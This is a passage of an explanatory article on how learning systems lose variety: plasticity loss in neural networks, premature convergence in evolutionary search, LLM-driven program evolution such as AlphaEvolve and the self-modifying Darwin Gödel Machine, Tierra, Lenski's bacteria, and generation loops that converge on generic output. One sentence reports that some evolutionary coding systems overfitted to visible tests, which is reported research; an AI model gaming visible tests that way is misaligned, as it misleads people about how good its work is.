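Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a few units a fresh start during training. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how to change each weight. The new method adds four steps to each update:

1. It scores every unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The old average counts for 99% and the latest value for 1%.
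2. It finds the lowest-scoring unit among those above a minimum age, such as 1,000 updates.
3. When a replacement is due, it gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output.
4. It protects the new unit until it reaches the minimum age. Without this protection, the unit would be replaced at once, because its outgoing weights of zero give it a score of zero.

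Replacements are rare. In the 100-class experiment, the replacement rate was 0.00001 per unit per update, so a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 updates. This low rate was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Random restarts add variety, much as mutation does in evolution, and the score limits them to units that contribute little.

The table compares several methods on the rearranged digits.

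| Method | What it does | Accuracy over successive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing extra | Rises, then falls steadily |
| Weight decay (L2) | Pulls all weights towards zero | Falls less, but units keep dying |
| Shrink and Perturb | Adds random noise to weight decay | Hardly falls if the noise is well chosen |
| Online normalisation | Rescales each layer's outputs | Better at first, later worse than ordinary training |
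| Full reset | Restarts the network for each task | Stays at the first task's level |
| Continual backpropagation | Restarts little-used units | Doesn't fall, and beats a full reset |

Weight decay alone kept the robot from collapsing only when it was so strong that the robot never found better ways of walking. Combined with continual backpropagation, weight decay a tenth as strong was enough.

The evidence on whether normalisation helps is conflicting. Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation was among the most effective remedies, and it also improved scores across 57 Atari games. Layer normalisation rescales a layer using only the current example, whereas online normalisation uses running averages from past examples. Those averages may be out of date after the task changes, which could explain the conflicting results.

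On the ImageNet pairs, a full reset ended only slightly behind continual backpropagation in accuracy, but it was much slower. On the 5,000th task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a reset network. A reset also erases everything the network has learned, which is a serious problem for a robot that stores little past data to relearn from.

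A newer method, *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), is intended as a compromise. It replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one whose singular values all equal 1. If the second row of the rank table were a weight matrix, FIRE would change it into the first row. The method adds less than 1% to training time, and it outperformed both ordinary training and standard resets in tests on images, text and reinforcement learning. In these tests, the network could still train on its old data.

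### Do language models lose plasticity?

Language models lose some plasticity during very long training, though the measured effects are much smaller than in the ImageNet experiment. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the main model never saw, and measured how quickly the copy's error fell.

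Practice in other languages helped at first, especially in larger models. The largest became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese by this measure. But every model eventually started to get worse. The two smallest did so right after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The onset roughly followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by only about 77%.

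With the unrounded exponent, the formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and at about 10 trillion for one with 8 billion. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, so this could matter in practice. However, a model with 8 billion weights is 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and the onset is only the start of a gradual decline.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language weren't the only cause. The model with 27 million weights had fallen back to its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. None of the usual internal measures consistently tracked the decline. In a model with 106 million weights, average weight size fell for 12 cycles while learning got worse. The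 12-million-weight model kept losing plasticity after the fifth cycle with no further rise in dormant units.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, but the mechanism may be partly different. In the paper's experiments on smaller models, longer training made existing abilities more fragile, so a weight change of the same size did more damage, which is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

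Narrow training can slow later learning much sooner. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical research text. The models became slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question answering, but no slower to learn more medical text. The researchers traced part of the problem to the output layer, which the training signal must pass through to reach the rest of the network. This layer had become worse at transmitting signals from the unrelated tasks. Restoring its original weights recovered some of the lost learning speed, and the recovery was greater where transmission had fallen further (a rank correlation of 0.83). This intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than the correlations for dormant units or weight size.

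Stronger weight decay may help here too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Models trained with weight decay above the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, sometimes even when their error beforehand was higher. In one long training run, raising weight decay to 0.3 increased the error before fine-tuning from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the results afterwards. It also lowered the rank of some of the matrices that control attention (how the model relates words to one another), so higher rank isn't always better for learning.

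### Variety inside the network and in its output

In this kind of stagnation, the network's features become less varied. The image classifier still used both labels on its 2,000th task, so counting its answers would not have revealed the problem. Conversely, a chat model that always tells the same joke may still have the features it needs to learn something new.

Ten fresh examples per round are enough to preserve most of the variety in a retraining loop that loses it only through drift. But the classifier declined even though it received 1,200 real, correctly labelled photographs for every task. It needed new variation in its weights, or some other way to keep them trainable.

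Features can also lose their variety through representation collapse in self-supervised learning, which trains networks without human labels. A common method shows a network two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and rewards it for representing them with similar lists of numbers, called codes. The network can get a perfect score by giving every picture the same code. The codes then have an effective rank of 1 and can't be used to tell a cat from a house. A model rewarded for agreement can take the same kind of shortcut by answering 0 to every question.

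Developers prevent a network from giving every picture the same code by changing the training method, for example by also rewarding different codes for different pictures or requiring the codes to vary by a minimum amount. Giving every picture the same code would not have helped Dohare and colleagues' classifier, because its training penalised it for confusing the two classes in each task. It still lost the features it needed to tell the next pair apart.

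## Evolutionary search and digital organisms

Restarting little-used units gives a neural network new variation to learn from. An evolutionary algorithm starts with plenty of variation because it works on a whole population of candidate solutions, but selection can remove most of it within a dozen generations. The search then continues but produces little except relatives of one solution. Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models existed, and it has returned in systems that use language models to write and alter programs. Simulated worlds with no set goal also tend to stop producing anything new, whereas bacteria in laboratory flasks have kept improving for tens of thousands of generations.

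### Premature convergence

A genetic algorithm represents each solution as a string of values, such as 20 zeros and ones. In each generation it scores the strings, selects parents, combines pairs of parents (crossover) and makes a few random changes (mutation). Tournament selection, a common way to choose parents, draws s strings at random, keeps the best as a parent, and repeats until there are enough parents.

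Takeover time measures how strongly a selection method favours the best solution. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds before a population that began with one copy of its best member consists entirely of copies of it. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes*, derive it for tournaments without crossover or mutation. Let Q be the share of the population that isn't the best solution. Such a string can win a tournament only if all s entrants are of that kind, so

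Q in the next generation = Q^s.

After t generations, Q is its starting value raised to the power s^t. In a population of n, it starts at 1 − 1/n, and takeover is complete when it has fallen to 1/n. Since ln(1 − 1/n) is about −1/n, this happens when s^t is about n ln n, which gives

t = [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s.

For 256 strings and tournaments of two, t is (5.55 + 1.71)/0.69, or about 10.5 generations. The best string's share rises from 0.4% at the start to 12% after five generations, 63% after eight and 98% after ten. A larger population adds little time, and a million strings would take only about 24 generations. With tournaments of 16, the population of 256 would converge in fewer than three. These figures are averages, and the best string has about a 13% chance of being left out of every tournament in the first generation.

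Once the strings are nearly identical, crossover can produce few new ones. If both parents have a 1 at some position, so does the child. Parents that differ at ten positions can have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different children, but parents that differ at two can have only four, and two of those are copies of the parents.

That leaves mutation. Suppose a better solution differs from the common one at three positions, and changing only one or two of them lowers the score. If each of the 20 positions mutates with probability 1/20, about one child in 19,000 has exactly the right three changes, so a population of 256 would take about 75 generations to produce one. If the better solution needed six changes, it would take about half a million generations. Researchers call it premature convergence when a population settles on one solution while a better one remains out of reach.

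Selection can narrow a population even when its solutions are equally good, because choosing parents at random causes drift. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) proposes a "noise takeover time" to measure this drift separately.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

The three-change example is deceptive, meaning that the steps leading to the better solution lower the score. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built a deceptive maze with dead ends close to the goal. A simulated robot in a dead end had to move further from the goal before it could reach it.

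They evolved the small neural networks that steered the robot, using an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections. In one version, a network's score depended on how close to the goal the robot finished. In another, the score depended only on the robot's novelty, measured as the average distance from its finishing point to the k nearest finishing points of other robots, including an archive of earlier robots that had been novel when they were tested. A third version assigned scores at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 networks.

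| Basis of the score | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and the goal-based search about 56,000. In the hard maze, the goal-based search did no better than random scoring because it kept favouring robots that stopped in the dead ends. Under novelty search, finishing in a dead end no longer scored well once several robots had done so, and the easiest way to finish somewhere new was to steer around more walls.

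That advantage depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for goal-based search. A robot could now score as novel by wandering slightly differently through the empty space outside, which took no skill at navigation.

Novelty search also depends on how novelty is defined. When finishing points were rounded to a four-by-four grid, the search still usually succeeded, but it took about three times as long. When robots that finished equally far from the goal counted as the same, even if they were in opposite corners, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Although novelty search has no set goal, someone still has to guide it by choosing a measure under which new behaviour tends to be useful.

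### Islands, niches and MAP-Elites

Most practical systems keep the goal and protect variety in other ways. The simplest is to divide the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. An island of 32 strings converges in about seven generations, even faster than a population of 256, but eight islands may converge on eight different solutions, which crossover can then combine. If migrants arrive too often, one solution takes over every island. Goldberg and Deb discuss both large populations and parallel ones as ways of delaying convergence, but regard neither as a general cure.

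Niching makes selection less likely to choose solutions that resemble many others in the population. One form divides each solution's score by the number of similar solutions. For example, if one kind of solution scores 10 and another scores 5, then in a population with 200 of the first kind and 100 of the second, every member has an adjusted score of 0.05. Neither kind gains on the other, whereas without the adjustment the better kind would take over.

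MAP-Elites sorts solutions into a grid by chosen features and keeps the best one found for each cell. If the solutions are programs, the grid might have ten bands of length and ten of running time. A new program competes only with the one already in its cell, so a short, slow program with a modest score can survive, and later serve as a parent, even if a long, fast one scores much higher. The archive can hold up to 100 programs, but they may not represent 100 different ideas, because one program padded with varying amounts of useless code could fill several cells. MAP-Elites therefore has the same weakness as novelty search, in that it protects diversity only as well as the chosen features capture it.

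### Evolution with language models

A language model can replace random mutation by reading a program and proposing a sensible change. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate automatically. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database.
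2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, and promising ones go into the database.

The database combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features the database balances against the score. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so including them in a prompt leads the model to make more varied proposals.

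Such a search can surpass the best known results before it stalls. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that could also be applied recursively to larger matrices needed 49 and had stood for 56 years. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes further constructions found with the same system.

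These successes don't show how much the varied population contributed, and neither do comparisons between systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source, island-based system. With the same budget, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, but both of those systems also have ways of protecting variety.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is a better test. An agent here is a language model plus the tools and instructions it uses to work on a task. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged, so the agent could improve only its tools and ways of working. In each iteration, the system picked an agent from an archive, had it propose and make a change to its own code, and tested the result on programming tasks. Every new agent that could still edit code joined the archive. Agents with high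 scores or few offspring were more likely to be picked as parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

The researchers compared this design with three reduced versions. The table gives the best agent's score after 80 iterations on subsets of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (bugs and feature requests from real Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages).

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
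|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system always modified its latest working agent, even when that agent was worse than its parent. Much of the 27-point gap on SWE-bench may therefore come from losing good agents rather than variety. The version that always modified the best agent could return to earlier successes, and it recovered about 17 of the 27 points. The other 10 points are a fairer estimate of the gain from also branching from weaker agents. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

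Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary about as much, an eight-point advantage there is unlikely to be luck. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so such comparisons are slow to repeat. The search used only 50 Polyglot tasks, and the best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Later work changed how the system chooses parents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine uses a measure based on clades, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can still look promising if its descendants do well.

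### When the mutations repeat themselves

Replacing random mutation with a language model can reduce the variety of programs that an evolutionary search produces. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) measured this effect in the absence of selection. A language model altered a small program, then altered the result, and so on for 300 steps, and the researchers accepted every valid change. The programs were written in a simple language and controlled an agent on a grid. The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct structures, which ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

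In 150 such chains, covering 50 wordings of the instruction, 87% visited fewer than 20 structures. Classical random mutation visited about 143, starting from the same programs. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. The wording of the instruction made a large and hard-to-predict difference, as these averages over 30 chains each show:

| Instruction asked for | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
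|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a program "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Most of these runs used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers also compared seven models more briefly. The least varied chain, from Claude Sonnet 4, visited six programs, all with the same structure. The most varied, from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on, visited 301 programs with 225 structures. Variety isn't always useful, and random mutation produces many useless variants. But if an evolutionary search relies on mutation to replace the variety that selection removes, it can't get that variety from a mutation step that keeps returning to the same few structures.

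Complete searches also repeat themselves. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four systems, five language models and 16 tasks. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The median gap between deletion and return was five iterations, and the share of repeats rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A repeated line may serve a new purpose, so the repetition is not necessarily wasted work, but we would expect this steady rise if a search were running out of new things to try.

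Most iterations were on branches that contributed nothing to the final best program, which was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type of change, but changes to the program's design or efficiency were more likely to raise the score.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much the later iterations of mathematical runs contributed. They took programs from the middle of the runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard optimisation method and 24 tests per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. In one geometry problem, the run had ended at 0.521, but tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. Tuning could thus have supplied most of the late progress in these runs with fewer resources. The best scores can also overstate how good a program is. On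 competitive programming problems, where a second set of tests stays hidden during the search, two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems.

### How a poor start becomes permanent

Unlike random mutation, which doesn't depend on what failed before, a language model reads a record of past attempts and tends to imitate them. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200 experiments and concludes that this record can trap a search. In one task, recovering the equation of an oscillating system from data, runs that didn't find a good equation early were unlikely to find one later. After 1,000 iterations, the best of ten OpenEvolve runs with the same task and settings had an error more than a thousand times smaller than the worst.

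Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, report a starker case. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two specialised tasks: setting a schedule for software that arranges the components of a chip, and writing fast programs for graphics processors. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve did worse than the same model answering directly, and failed to improve as they went on. Lu and colleagues offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule. If A is an excellent program and C is the record of earlier attempts in the prompt, then

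P(A given C) / P(A) = P(C given A) / P(C).

Suppose all the earlier attempts rest on a wrong assumption, which the excellent program contradicts. The model might produce a record of such attempts 20% of the time in general, but only 2% of the time alongside the excellent program. Having the record as input then cuts the model's chance of writing the excellent program to a tenth of what it was. The next attempts are likely to share the wrong assumption and be added to the record. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments fit this account but don't prove it.

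The two teams propose different remedies. Yan and colleagues measure each improvement as a fraction of the remaining distance to the target, so a fall in error from 0.8 to 0.6 counts the same as one from 0.08 to 0.06. When a running average of this fraction drops too low, the system either returns to an earlier state and discards what came after, or borrows from another island. Backtracking removes the misleading record, which a larger budget would only lengthen.

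Lu and colleagues instead train the model on its own better programs. They keep these programs in an archive and add a near-duplicate only if its score is clearly higher. After training on four chips, the model did better on average across 16 chips than either evolutionary system did with the original model. The model thus learns from its past output as well as reading it, and what it learns depends on an external score.

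### Tierra

All these searches have a target that someone chose, and a search may stop simply because it has come close to that target. Artificial life researchers have tried removing the target, hoping that evolution would then keep producing new things as it has in nature.

The best-known attempt is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed it in computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Copying errors and random changes produced variants. When memory filled up, the system removed programs, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. Tierra did not score programs, but those that copied themselves faster or lasted longer became more common.

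Shorter programs soon appeared, since they take less time to copy. Some had only 45 instructions and lacked copying code. A program in Tierra finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the search can extend into a neighbour's code. The programs without copying code reproduced by running their neighbours', and Ray called them parasites. Some hosts evolved so that parasites couldn't use their code. Others, the hyperparasites, diverted a parasite's processing time into making copies of themselves. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved later, as did cheats that exploited the groups.

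Ray had designed none of these. But the burst of new relationships didn't last, and long runs settled into small, efficient programs and minor variations on them, even though mutation continued at the same rate. In the later 1990s, Ray extended Tierra across a network of computers to give the programs a larger and more varied world, but this didn't produce lasting growth in complexity either.

### Measuring whether evolution has stalled

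Mutation constantly creates new types, so counting new types can't show whether evolution has stalled. In 1992, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting only those that last. Their evolutionary activity statistics give each component, such as a genotype (one exact version of a program), a counter that goes up by one for each time step the component is present. If three genotypes have been present for 100, 40 and 10 steps, the mean cumulative activity is 50.

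A type can also last by luck, so researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the simulation with the same numbers of births, deaths and mutations, in which organisms reproduce and die at random. If counters in the shadow hardly ever pass 60, a genotype that reaches 100 in the real run has probably lasted because it was useful. New activity is the rate at which components cross the threshold set by the shadow.

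Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder later used these measures to sort evolving systems into three classes, in which adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. In an unbounded system, significant new components keep appearing while diversity or mean activity continues to grow. They placed the fossil record of roughly the past half-billion years in that class, and classified Echo, a simulated ecology designed by John Holland, as bounded.

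One objection is that the result depends on what counts as a component. If the components are genotypes, a parasite that changes how the whole population lives counts for no more than a slightly shorter copy of its host, and a new relationship between two old genotypes doesn't count at all. The measures can also miss novelty in a fast arms race, where a better type replaces each useful one before its count reaches the threshold. Passing the test may also prove too little. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that Geb, a small simulated world of competing neural networks, met the criteria for unbounded evolution, although its contents are not comparable to those of the living world.

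So the statistics are better at showing that one kind of novelty has dried up than at showing that all novelty has. In Tierra, the decline was also plain to observers who simply read the programs, and researchers have offered three main explanations:

- The environment was too simple. Once a program copied itself quickly and resisted parasites, it had little else to get better at.
- The genetic language was too limited. Programs could rearrange the available instructions, but they couldn't evolve a new sense or a new kind of contact with the world.
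- The world was too small. Memory for 60,000 instructions holds only 750 programs of the original length, which leaves few mutants to try at any time and little room for different ways of life to develop apart.

The explanations don't exclude each other, and a larger world is often a more varied one too, so tests have rarely separated them.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* is a useful test of whether a simple environment is enough to stop evolution. In 1988, he started 12 populations from the same ancestor in flasks with a little glucose as food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, generations. At that rate, 50,000 generations take nearly 21 years.

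The researchers freeze samples at regular intervals and can revive them. They measure fitness by growing later bacteria in the same flask as the ancestor and taking the ratio of their growth rates, so 1 means no difference. By 50,000 generations, average fitness had reached about 1.7. Most of the gain came early, which raised the question of whether fitness was approaching an upper limit.

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for fitness w after t generations. The plateau curve is

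w = 1 + ct/(t + d),

which can never exceed 1 + c. The power law is

w = (1 + bt)^a,

which slows down continually but has no upper limit. The two can look almost the same for a long time. In this illustration, with round values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.005 for the power law, the constants of the plateau curve (c = 0.75, d = 5,560) make it agree at 10,000 and 20,000 generations:

| Generations | Power law | Plateau |
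|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 20,000 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.34 | 1.75 |

The power law fitted the real measurements better than the plateau curve did. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness closely, while the plateau curve underestimated it. The team could derive the power law by assuming that a beneficial mutation helps less the fitter its carrier already is, and that beneficial mutations in different cells compete with one another.

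No formula fitted to 50,000 generations can show that improvement will never end, and bacteria can't divide arbitrarily fast. But fitness was still rising long after a search like those of Pelleriti and colleagues would have stopped improving, in an environment that stayed the same every day. A simple environment therefore can't fully explain why Tierra stagnated. Each flask starts the day with several million cells, compared with Tierra's several hundred programs, and a bacterial genome has more than four million letters.

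But fitness can rise without continuing novelty, and most of the bacteria's gains were improvements at living on glucose. The clearest exception came after about 31,000 generations, when one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. When Lenski's group revived frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again, the ability reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made it possible, much as weaker agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive led to its best one.

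## Repeated generation without retraining

A language model that repeatedly alters one program may keep returning to the same few structures, even though its weights never change and nothing selects among the programs. This happened in Gurkan and colleagues' chains of repeated alterations. Output also narrows when fixed models work on their own pictures, answers and conversations. Such a model keeps all its abilities, so restarting with different input can often restore the lost variety. But if people use the output or search engines index it in the meantime, the sameness can spread beyond the model.

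### A chain that forgets its start

When a fixed model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result, and so on, each version depends only on the one before, so the process is a Markov chain. The retraining loop that ends with a single type is also a Markov chain, but a type that disappears from that loop can't return. A fixed model can usually produce a lost type again, so its chain doesn't have to end in one type. Instead, the probability of each text approaches a fixed value, whatever the first text was. These long-run probabilities are called the stationary distribution.

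Variety can still fall sharply. Suppose 100 chains start from 100 different texts, and the stationary distribution gives five texts equal probability. The effective number of texts across the chains then falls from 100 to about five, although each chain may keep moving among the five.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what determines the stationary distribution for a chain of ideal learners. Every learner starts with the same prior, which is the probability it gives each possible language before hearing any examples. It hears examples from the previous learner and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and produces examples for the next learner.

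In their two-language example, the prior is 60% for language A and 40% for language B. The languages use a certain word in the same way for half of all objects and in opposite ways for the rest. Each learner hears about one object, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. If the languages agree about the object, the example is uninformative and the learner picks A 60% of the time. If the example fits only A, the learner picks A 97% of the time, and if it fits only B, 7% of the time. After a speaker of B, the next learner therefore picks A with probability

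0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.07 ≈ 0.36.

The same calculation gives a 24% chance of moving from A to B. The table shows how likely each learner is to speak A.

| Learner | First learner spoke A | First learner spoke B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 76% | 36% |
| 3 | 66% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 56% |
| 6 | 60% | 59% |

By the sixth learner, the first learner's language hardly matters, and both chains are close to the 60% in the prior. At 60%, the flows in the two directions are equal, since 24% of 60% equals 36% of 40%.

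Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens with any number of languages. If one learner's language follows the prior, the examples it produces have exactly the probabilities that the next learner expected before hearing any. Averaging the updated probabilities over those examples gives back the prior:

Σ P(language | examples) × P(examples) = P(language).

The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain, and the chain converges to it from any starting language, provided that every language can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle. If the two languages never agreed and speakers never made mistakes, every learner would adopt its predecessor's language, and the first language would persist forever. A chain that alternates forever between two states also fails to converge.

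The outcome is much less varied if each learner adopts the most likely language instead of sampling. In the example, A's long-run share is then 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so even a slight preference for A is enough to make nearly everyone speak it. Generating text at a low temperature may have a similar effect.

*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) confirmed the main prediction in an experiment where people learned mathematical functions from earlier participants' answers. Language models aren't ideal Bayesian learners, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but it suggests that the output of a long chain will reflect the model's tendencies more than the initial input.

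### From a prime minister to a red room

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran two fixed models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the text for the next picture. The researchers used a novelty search to collect 100 very different opening texts and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures between 0.1 and 1.3, which made 700 chains.

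One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures showed what might be a politician with a newspaper, then people reading in a library, then an increasingly grand library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other chains ended in stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or rustic buildings. Hintze and colleagues grouped all 700 final descriptions into 12 motifs and called the result "visual elevator music".

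Raising the temperature increased the average distance between successive descriptions from 0.13 to about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means the same direction in meaning, but the chains still reached the same motifs. This distance levelled off after about 20 rounds and never fell to zero, so the chains kept moving within a motif.

The evidence that the pictures narrowed to a few motifs is stronger than the evidence that there are 12 of them. The clustering method divides any set of texts into groups, and it found between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers analysed each temperature separately. A motif such as "natural landscapes and animals" also covers many different pictures. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have encouraged dramatic scenes, and the 50-word limit discarded detail in every round.

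Other models gave similar results. The team paired four image generators with four describing models and ran 40 chains for each of the 16 pairs, and all of them ended in clusters of similar images. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in step size, compared with 0.2% for the image generator. Hintze and colleagues think the motifs reflect the images common in training data, which is plausible, but they didn't vary the training data to test this.

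Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports that in a few chains of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another stock motif several hundred rounds later. A Markov chain behaves this way when it has several regions that it rarely leaves, so the loop seems to be converging on a narrow stationary distribution. This is a form of mode collapse rather than model collapse, because the models could still draw a prime minister if asked.

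A stable chain doesn't by itself show that variety has fallen. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), a similar loop often started from photographs of faces, and successive images generally scored above 0.75 for similarity from the second round onward. But a chain that copied its first picture perfectly would score even higher while losing no variety. To detect a loss of variety, researchers have to compare chains from different starting points, as Hintze and colleagues did.

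### Answers based on a model's own articles

A chatbot with a search tool can read its own earlier answers if someone has published them. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Druck and Smith simulated what happens when those documents increasingly come from the model itself. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, starting with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited.

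In each round, the model answered a question ten times from the documents in its prompt, then expanded one or more of the answers into articles. In "Replace All", ten new articles replaced all the documents each round. In "Replace One", a new article replaced one document each round. "Search" added one article per round to a pool that still contained the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

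For questions that asked for a list, such as the best Twitch streamers, Druck and Smith counted the answers as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same items. For other open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they counted the answers as collapsed if the two answers in every sampled pair paraphrased each other. The table gives the percentage of questions with collapsed answers at the start and end.

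| Version and model | Lists | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 → 88 | 30 → 91 |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 → 88 | 21 → 95 |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3 → 80 | 7 → 69 |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 → 92 | 11 → 98 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2 → 77 | 32 → 75 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7 → 74 | 8 → 83 |

No collapse occurred in a control run without articles written by the model. After just one of the model's articles had replaced an original page, answers to 23% of the list questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when its articles had replaced every page.

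The model cited its own articles far more often than other documents. At that stage of the Replace One runs on lists, it cited 39% of its own articles, 9% of the original pages that a detector classified as AI-written, and 7% of those classified as human. This was partly because its articles answered the question more directly. But after controlling for eight measures of quality, a document's chance of being cited was still about 26 percentage points higher if the model had written it. Druck and Smith couldn't tell whether this was because of the articles' writing style or because they reached the conclusion the model would have reached anyway.

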